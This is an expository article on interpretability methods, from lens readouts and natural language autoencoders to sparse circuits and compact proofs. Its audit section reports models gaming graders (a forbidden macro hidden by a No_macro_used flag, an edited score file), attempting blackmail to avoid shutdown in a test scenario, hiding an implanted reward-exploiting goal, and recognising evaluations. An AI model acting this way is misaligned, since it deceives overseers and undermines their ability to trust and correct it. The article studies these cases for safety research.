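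They also list differences between the brain and Claude. In the brain, a barely visible image either triggers a sudden, widespread burst of activity, called ignition, or fades away. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown anything similar in Claude. Anthropic then fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This measurement did not use the lens, so it is also independent evidence that something changes at about the depth where the readouts become meaningful.

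Capacity is harder to compare with that of human working memory, which can hold three or four items. About 25 lens vectors are active at once, but many are near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

Other differences are more basic. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, while the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. Loops between brain areas keep a thought active, but a language model passes each token through its layers only once. Its later layers and the text it writes can partly replace those loops. Claude also has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting change in its weights.

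Removing part of the J-space made Claude's accounts of its own experience flatter and more mechanical. It had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of what imaginary people were feeling, so the result is weak evidence about whether Claude feels anything. Dehaene and Naccache think that a full account of how a system processes conscious information would leave nothing more about experience to explain. Many philosophers disagree, and results from the lens can't show who is right.

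The comparison is more useful for suggesting experiments. In one test, people must deliberately avoid an automatic response. In Anthropic's version, a passage mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the country they implied or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the earlier layers of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but the model named France about five times as often when it was supposed to name a different country.

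### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

The lens can produce only a list of tokens, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted whole sentences. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of an ordinary token vector and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes the average of

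$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The researchers report the share of variance explained, from 0 for always guessing the average activation to 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

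Two copies can't do this without further training, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in that form and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained both copies on these guesses. This training gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

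One test reused the couplet about a carrot that Lindsey and colleagues had used to study planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the end of the first line, the description of Opus 4.6's activation already mentioned "rabbit", the final rhyme. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then added a multiple of the difference between them to the residual stream. When the multiple was large enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and mostly used "mouse" or "house", though the method succeeded only about half the time and some lines were garbled.

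### False descriptions that reconstruct well

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true. Suppose a model has only two kinds of activation, one for tax law and one for knitting. The verbalizer could describe the first as poetry and the second as chess, and the reconstructor could learn to map each description back to the right activation. Reconstruction would be perfect even though both descriptions were false. Something similar happened in early runs without the prepared start, when some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as their scores improved.

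Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the information did not depend much on the exact wording. But this test would not detect the code in the example, because "poetry" keeps its meaning when translated into French.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested this possibility by comparing two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One was trained in the normal way. The other used deliberately false statements about each passage, written by Claude, as its starting guesses. After reinforcement learning, the normal version explained 70 per cent of the variance and the other 68 per cent. Yet only 7.6 per cent of the claims in the normal version's descriptions fitted the text, and 0.7 per cent of those in the other's. The normal version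 had started at 21 per cent, so training to reconstruct had made its descriptions less accurate.

The false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly and had roughly the right theme, which may have been enough for the reconstructor. Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. A sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, added to every starting guess, disappeared within 100 training steps because it took up space without helping reconstruction. The experiment used a small, old model and less data than Anthropic's own version for that model, but it shows that a score of 0.7 is compatible with descriptions that are almost entirely wrong.

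Opus 4.6's autoencoder was much more accurate, although its reconstruction score was lower. According to the same post, 64 per cent of its claims about themes were true, compared with 28 per cent of claims about particular names and 24 per cent about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were often related to the text in this way. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true claims also damaged reconstruction more than removing false ones, but this effect was too noisy to check any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training.

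All these checks compare descriptions with the text the model was reading. Researchers can use them to verify that a passage mentions a Korean king, but not that the model suspects it is being tested, so they also look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm those by other methods.

### What the readouts found in audits

The descriptions helped researchers investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian well before the model replied in it, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. These examples are stronger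 evidence for the explanation than the descriptions, but the researchers knew what to look for because of the descriptions.

In another case, a rigged tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the reported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive.

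The evidence about Claude Mythos Preview is less complete. The model used a macro in a task that forbade macros and added a variable called No_macro_used, set to True. The descriptions presented this as a way to mislead a grader. To study awareness of rewards further, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave more odd numbers. This supports the general idea but doesn't confirm the account of what Mythos Preview was doing.

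Whether a model recognises a test matters for every other result in an audit, because the model might behave worse when it thinks the situation is real. The system card for Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published with the model, describes suppressing the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and repeating tests of misalignment, deception and sycophancy. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations that users had allowed to be used for training.

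To get these percentages, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any one of them mentioned a test. If each description had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so by mistake, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count, so the percentages don't estimate how often the model believed it was in a test. Comparisons between them are safer, since the measured rate rose when the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts also tended to lower the rate, although several of the differences were within the noise.

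The method also missed suspicions that the model had stated openly. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it has an opportunity to blackmail the engineer. Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test in more cases than the descriptions showed. The 50 sampled tokens could easily miss the short passage where it stated this suspicion, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it.

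Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on a similar blackmail test with Sonnet 4.5. Before the model wrote anything, the readouts included "fake" and "fictional", as well as "leverage" and "threat". The researchers then removed the directions for words connected with testing and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 13 of these 180 runs, compared with none of the 180 original runs. Recognising the test therefore contributed to its good behaviour, though it still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs.

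The researchers also applied the lens to transcripts from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the readout as it typed the false values. The researchers did not intervene as they had in the blackmail test, so the only evidence is the readout and the visible behaviour. The word might reflect the model's intention, or its recognition that such an edit is usually manipulation.

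Researchers can test these methods on models with deliberately implanted goals, because they already know the right answer. One such model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, and neither word appeared for a version without the hidden goal. But the researchers knew which words to look for. In a fairer test, an AI auditor had to discover the motive itself. With a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent without one. The autoencoder read a layer where earlier work had already found a relevant feature. One trained on a later layer revealed some of the odd behaviours but not the motive, and the auditor of an unfamiliar model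 would not know which layer to choose.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card for this later model underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that most of the evaluators come from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. That concern applies to the autoencoders too, because Claude models wrote the starting guesses, judged the claims and graded the auditor's reports. Two of the researchers did check some of this work by reading 186 descriptions, and they agreed with the automated grader on test awareness 97 per cent of the time.

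Compute limits how much of an audit the autoencoders can cover. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, which are common in their audits. The lens needs little enough compute to run on far more text, and auditors could use its readouts to choose which passages to describe in full.

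### Who can inspect a closed model

Both methods need the model's activations, and building a lens or an autoencoder also requires its weights, so outsiders can build them only for open-weight models. Anthropic has released code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia has demonstrations of both methods on open models. Training an autoencoder for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors for the reinforcement learning alone. Outsiders have built autoencoders too. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, describes one that explains about 78 per cent of the variance at one layer of an open Qwen model, though that figure doesn't measure how many of its descriptions are true.

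Outsiders can normally send Claude prompts and read its replies, but can't see the activations that produced them. Developers do let selected organisations test models before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, for example, has sections on testing by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety organisation. But behavioural testing doesn't require access to a model's activations, so these testers may not be able to check a readout of them.

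Dehaene and Naccache had unusually good access for outsiders, but they still worked by suggesting experiments to Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, whose team ran some of them and reported the results. Others can repeat the methods on open models, but this can't confirm what Anthropic found inside Claude. Sometimes outsiders can't even reproduce the behaviour being studied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the experiment with odd and even numbers depended on small details of how they ran Opus 4.6 and did not seem to work through the public interface.

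## Explaining a whole network

The Jacobian lens and the natural language autoencoders translate one activation at a time, and an attribution graph explains the choice of one token. But the bank's lawyers need an account that covers every part of a model and every input. Researchers have attempted such accounts only for networks much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, and in some cases they trained the network to be easy to interpret.

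### Proofs about picking the largest number

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny models to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but has only one layer, one attention head, no MLP block and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models are right on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

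The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 39, 39, 40, 39, the 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as each 39, or about 53 per cent of the total. That is normally enough for the network to output 40.

Researchers usually test an account like this with ablations on a sample of inputs. Gross and colleagues used the account to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all inputs. The most obvious proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 50 and the last is 30. If the model picks 50 when the remaining numbers are all 10s and when they are all 20s, it will also pick 50 when they are a mix of the two. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most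 three different numbers.

The shortest proofs use more of the explanation. The attention a number gets depends almost entirely on its size, so these proofs can treat many small numbers alike or replace the whole table of attention scores with one simple pattern. They then assume that everything the simplification ignores causes the largest possible error.

| Proof | Operations | Values left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
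|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Treat many small numbers alike | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 4,000 | 67.5% |

The unexplained values are those someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully, even if the explanation is right. One short proof that used a cruder estimate of the errors guaranteed only 0.0003 per cent accuracy for models that are almost never wrong.

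The guarantees are weak because small errors add up in the worst case. For example, an explanation might ignore 100 effects, each of which moves a score by 0.1 up or down. Together they typically move the score by about 1 if their signs are unrelated, but by 10 if they all point the same way. A model whose correct answer leads by 3 is safe in practice, but a proof has to allow for a shift of 10 unless someone can show that the effects don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise stays small, which would make the problem worse in networks with many layers. They suggest settling for estimates of typical errors, but these would not give the lawyers a guarantee.

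Even so, the method is useful for grading explanations. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging the accuracy and simplicity of explanations, whatever method produced them. A plausible explanation that ignores half the mechanism would give a poor guarantee. But most of what a language model does has no exact definition, unlike this task. Gross and colleagues also concede that their proofs gave no new insight into how the models work.

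### Training a network to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make models easier to interpret by changing how they are trained. They trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, so the model has little room to spread a concept over many neurons.

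They wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do the task with every other component frozen at its average activation. Each circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

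One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron is active on any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or single channels) connected by nine weights. But its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the explanation covers only one of their uses.

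A circuit for closing nested lists gave a better test because it led to a prediction about failures. The model has to write two closing brackets after a list within a list, and one after a simple list. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. Two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake the nested list for a simple one. In tests, long lists did cause this mistake in the complete model and in dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list could also cause the opposite mistake.

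Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of the same ability. If a dense model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. At a fixed size, making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

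They therefore don't expect to train leading models this way. One alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This suggests the two models represent the type of mark in related ways, but an experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

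Even the sparse models are not fully explained. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose tasks that looked simple. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights could be interpreted on their own, far more than in dense models. Excluding the zero weights matters because they do nothing and are trivial to explain. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, counting them would make 99.9 per cent of the model seem explained without any of the non-zero weights being interpreted.

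### Taking the weights apart

A method that works on ordinary models would avoid the cost of sparse training. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took apart a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token tables. Four of the eight researchers work at Goodfire. They wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

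$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Wx \approx \sum_c (v_c\cdot x)\,u_c.$$

Each subcomponent computes v·x, which is how much of the direction v is in the input x, and adds that amount of the direction u to the output. If v·x is zero, the subcomponent contributes nothing for that token. The subcomponents add up to the model's own weights, whereas sparse autoencoders and transcoders use a second network that approximates the model's activations.

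A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so training favors a split in which each token needs few subcomponents. A separate network estimates which ones are needed. The researchers test its estimates by removing the subcomponents it marks as unneeded, wholly or partly, in random combinations and in adversarial combinations chosen to do the most harm. Removing them all at once, though easier, can hide a mistake. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both has no effect, but removing either alone does. The adversarial combinations expose this, and both subcomponents then count as needed.

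The stricter test also rules out decompositions that only memorize the model's outputs. Such a decomposition could have a separate piece for each training text, which produces the right output for that text and is switched off for all others. It would match the model perfectly without explaining how the model works. It would fail the stricter test as soon as the adversary switched some of the other pieces back on.

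The model had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used about 10,000, and an average token needed 205. The number in use hardly changed when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times as many. Transcoder features, by contrast, kept splitting as the dictionary grew. Many subcomponents had recognisable roles, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". Some spanned several attention heads. One pair directs attention to recent tokens in several heads, so a researcher who examined each head separately would see only part of the mechanism.

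The researchers measured what the decomposition loses by asking how far through training the original model had the same loss.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Those with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

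The 82 per cent figure shows only that the pieces add up to nearly the whole model. The 12 per cent figure is a better measure of the short explanation, because it was measured using only the pieces that the method identifies as relevant to each token. It is similar to the 10 per cent that OpenAI reported for GPT-4's dictionary, which replaced a single layer. Here the researchers decomposed every layer, but the model was far smaller.

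The adversary also succeeded when it had more time. The gap between the original and altered models' predictions, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 40 after 320 steps. So some combinations of supposedly irrelevant pieces can wreck the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, but they don't know how much to require. They don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can also exploit faint interference that would never matter in ordinary use.

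Reading 10,000 subcomponents at one minute each would take a month of full-time work, and reading all of the about 50 million pairs at the same rate would take more than 400 working years. Bushnaq and colleagues traced only a few behaviours by hand, and concede that they have not yet explained how the subcomponents interact through the model's nonlinear functions. They did use their understanding to change how the model predicts emoticons by editing a single subcomponent.

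### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Software can search for circuits, but the number of candidates is enormous. Llama-3.1-8B has about 10^95 sets of 20 neurons. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether an algorithm could avoid trying every candidate. They studied simple networks like those in a language model's MLP blocks, and treated each neuron as a unit.

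One problem is to decide whether a circuit of at most 20 neurons, or any other chosen number, can by itself reproduce a network's output on one input. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but the problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm that solved it quickly for every network could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. The problem stays hard for shallow networks, and finding a circuit close to the smallest size is also hard. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input makes the problem harder still.

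Some easier versions of the problem can be solved quickly. For example, a researcher might accept a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, even if many of its other neurons are unnecessary. One way to find such a circuit is to list all the neurons and shorten the list. The full list works and an empty one doesn't, so at some length, dropping one more neuron breaks the circuit. Repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths finds such a point in about 19 runs for a network with as many neurons as Llama-3.1-8B. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular search methods, which remove one component at a time, mostly solve this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits these methods find often include unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

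These results concern the worst case, so they need not apply to trained networks. Schools produce timetables even though timetabling is also hard in the worst case. A trained network might have a regular structure that makes its circuits easy to find, and weight-sparse training is meant to create such a structure. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They also show how to translate some of the problems into logic puzzles, for which good software already exists.

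Many estimates of how long hard searches must take relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so such estimates now need more care. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days.

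The NP-hardness results stand because they don't depend on the hypothesis. But any claim that relied on it to show that a circuit search must take exponential time has lost its support. The hypothesis was also a reason to believe that some searches stay slow even when the circuit or the network's depth is small. That belief is now less secure, but the refutation doesn't show that it is false or make large searches practical. A search that took 2^(n/log₂n) steps for n neurons would grow more slowly than exponentially, but would still need about 2^50,000 steps for a million neurons.

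### Several circuits that all work

Even if finding a circuit were easy, it wouldn't rule out other explanations, because a network may contain several circuits that explain its behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues showed this in networks that compute logic gates and are small enough to search thoroughly. They found many different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and they could often interpret a single circuit as several different algorithms.

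A network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs a and b is on, shows how this happens. Suppose it has four hidden neurons:

$$p = a \text{ or } b, \quad q = a \text{ and } b, \quad r = a \text{ and not } b, \quad s = b \text{ and not } a.$$

The output is true if p − q + r + s is more than ½. With only p and q, the network gives the right answer on all four inputs, and its method is "either, but not both". With only r and s, it is also always right, but its method is "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two circuits share no neurons. In all, six of the 16 possible subsets of neurons give the right answer on every input. Ablating either pair alone doesn't change the output, so each pair looks unnecessary.

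A version of the stricter test from Bushnaq and colleagues, applied to all four inputs together, would favour p and q. If those two stay on, the output is right whatever happens to r and s. If r and s stay on, an adversary can switch off q alone and produce a wrong answer when both inputs are on. However, the test doesn't always single out one explanation, because if a network has two identical neurons and either is enough, both pass.

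In language models, too, different methods of analysis can lead to different circuits for the same behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this as perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examined the criteria that Wang and colleagues had used for the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small. A circuit can pass all of these criteria and still contain a smaller circuit that also passes.

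An engineer who only wants to predict a network's output can use any circuit that predicts it correctly, but one who wants to switch off a behaviour needs to know every route to it. In the XOR network, both circuits give the right output on every possible input. Nobody can test a language model on every input, so two circuits that agree on 10,000 test prompts may disagree on the prompt that leads to a disclosure.

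### Whether a short explanation exists

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott say they think the aim of explaining a whole network is mistaken. They point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a much simpler model could probably do the same job. They also argue that any explanation short enough to understand would leave out the unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

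Some critics of interpretability research compare AI models to other complex systems that people don't explain in full detail. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and a driver often can't say why one parking space seemed better than the next. These critics also cite past disappointments, including feature visualisation and sparse autoencoders, and describe the returns on interpretability as "roughly nonexistent".

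A kilobyte contains 8,000 bits and a terabyte 8 trillion, so a paragraph can't specify everything a model does if the model makes real use of even a small part of its capacity. This argument applies even to the models that pick the largest number. A single sentence explains them, and a programmer could replace them with one line of code, but that sentence omits the small effects that prevent a short proof from guaranteeing much more than 70 per cent accuracy.

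But an explanation doesn't have to replace the model. One sentence can explain how to look someone up in a telephone directory with a million entries. Much of a language model's size presumably comes from storing facts, which nobody needs to shorten. The bracket counter is also evidence against the claim that short explanations lose the unusual cases. Its explanation describes the mechanism in a few lines, and researchers used it to discover that long lists would cause mistakes. A description of the model's usual behaviour would have missed this.

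How long an explanation has to be therefore depends on the question. A few steps might explain why one balance was disclosed, but the explanation the lawyers need could be very long even if each route to a disclosure is simple. Size is a much stronger argument against the possibility of a complete guarantee than against that of useful explanations of particular behaviours.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, by finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and strengthening or weakening them. This is close to what linear probes and steering do, and it takes little enough computation to use on large models. Unusual cases are still a problem, however. The Apollo probe, for example, typically did little better than chance on models trained to conceal something. The comparison with the weather is also incomplete, because meteorologists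 know that temperature and pressure summarise the behaviour of air well enough for forecasting, but nobody has yet found equally reliable summaries for a language model.

### Full understanding, partial understanding and AI readers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty in an April 2025 essay. He thought that something like an MRI scan for AI might be possible within five to ten years, but that very powerful systems might arrive sooner. He therefore argued that developers should put much more effort into interpretability at once, to avoid deploying such systems without knowing how they work. This is a good reason to hurry if the goal is achievable, but it isn't evidence that the goal is achievable. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a real MRI scan shows blood flow in regions of the brain and can't trace a thought neuron by neuron, so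 the comparison suits their approach better.

Leo Gao defends the more ambitious goal of understanding a model's computations completely. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020. If large and small models use similar circuits, researchers could learn from the sparse ones what to look for in the others. The bracket counter's weakness also appeared in dense models, which is a small piece of evidence for this. But Gao and colleagues admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

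Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues that researchers should aim for partial understanding that helps with a specific problem. He recommends that they choose tasks where they can measure success, try simple methods such as probes first, and treat interpretability as one safeguard among several. Two monitors that each miss a quarter of attacks would together miss about 6 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated, but the second would add nothing if both missed the same attacks. Partial methods can therefore be useful without explaining the whole network, though someone has to test how their failures overlap.

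AI agents already write descriptions of neurons, and they might help both camps. Bushnaq and colleagues plan to automate the tracing they did by hand. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits in more capable models may be too large for people to understand without such help, and suspect that a lack of good units to describe has held automation back. An agent could work through millions of components and answer a person's questions about them, so an explanation wouldn't need to fit in a paragraph. This weakens the argument from human memory.

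People would then have to check the agents' work. Suppose agents describe all 254 million neurons in Kimi K3's expert layers, and a person checks a random 1,000 descriptions at ten minutes each. This takes about a month of full-time work and gives a good estimate of the overall error rate. But if 1 per cent of the descriptions are wrong, that is about 2.5 million mistakes, and nobody knows where most of them are. If an agent has deliberately misdescribed one important neuron, the chance that the sample includes it is about one in 250,000. Undetected errors matter most when the agents are copies or close relatives of the model under examination, since they may share its faults.

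Experiments can catch some false descriptions, for example by testing whether a description correctly predicts the effect of a change to the network. Proofs would be a stronger check, because a computer can verify each step regardless of who wrote it. Agents have become good at writing machine-checked proofs in mathematics, including the one that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. To prove claims about a large model, they would have to overcome the accumulation of small errors that weakened the guarantees for models with 8,300 weights. People would also have to specify exactly what the agents should prove. "The output is the largest of four numbers" is easy to state precisely, but "the model never discloses a customer's balance to someone else" requires a definition of disclosure that covers hints, paraphrases and answers spread over several messages.
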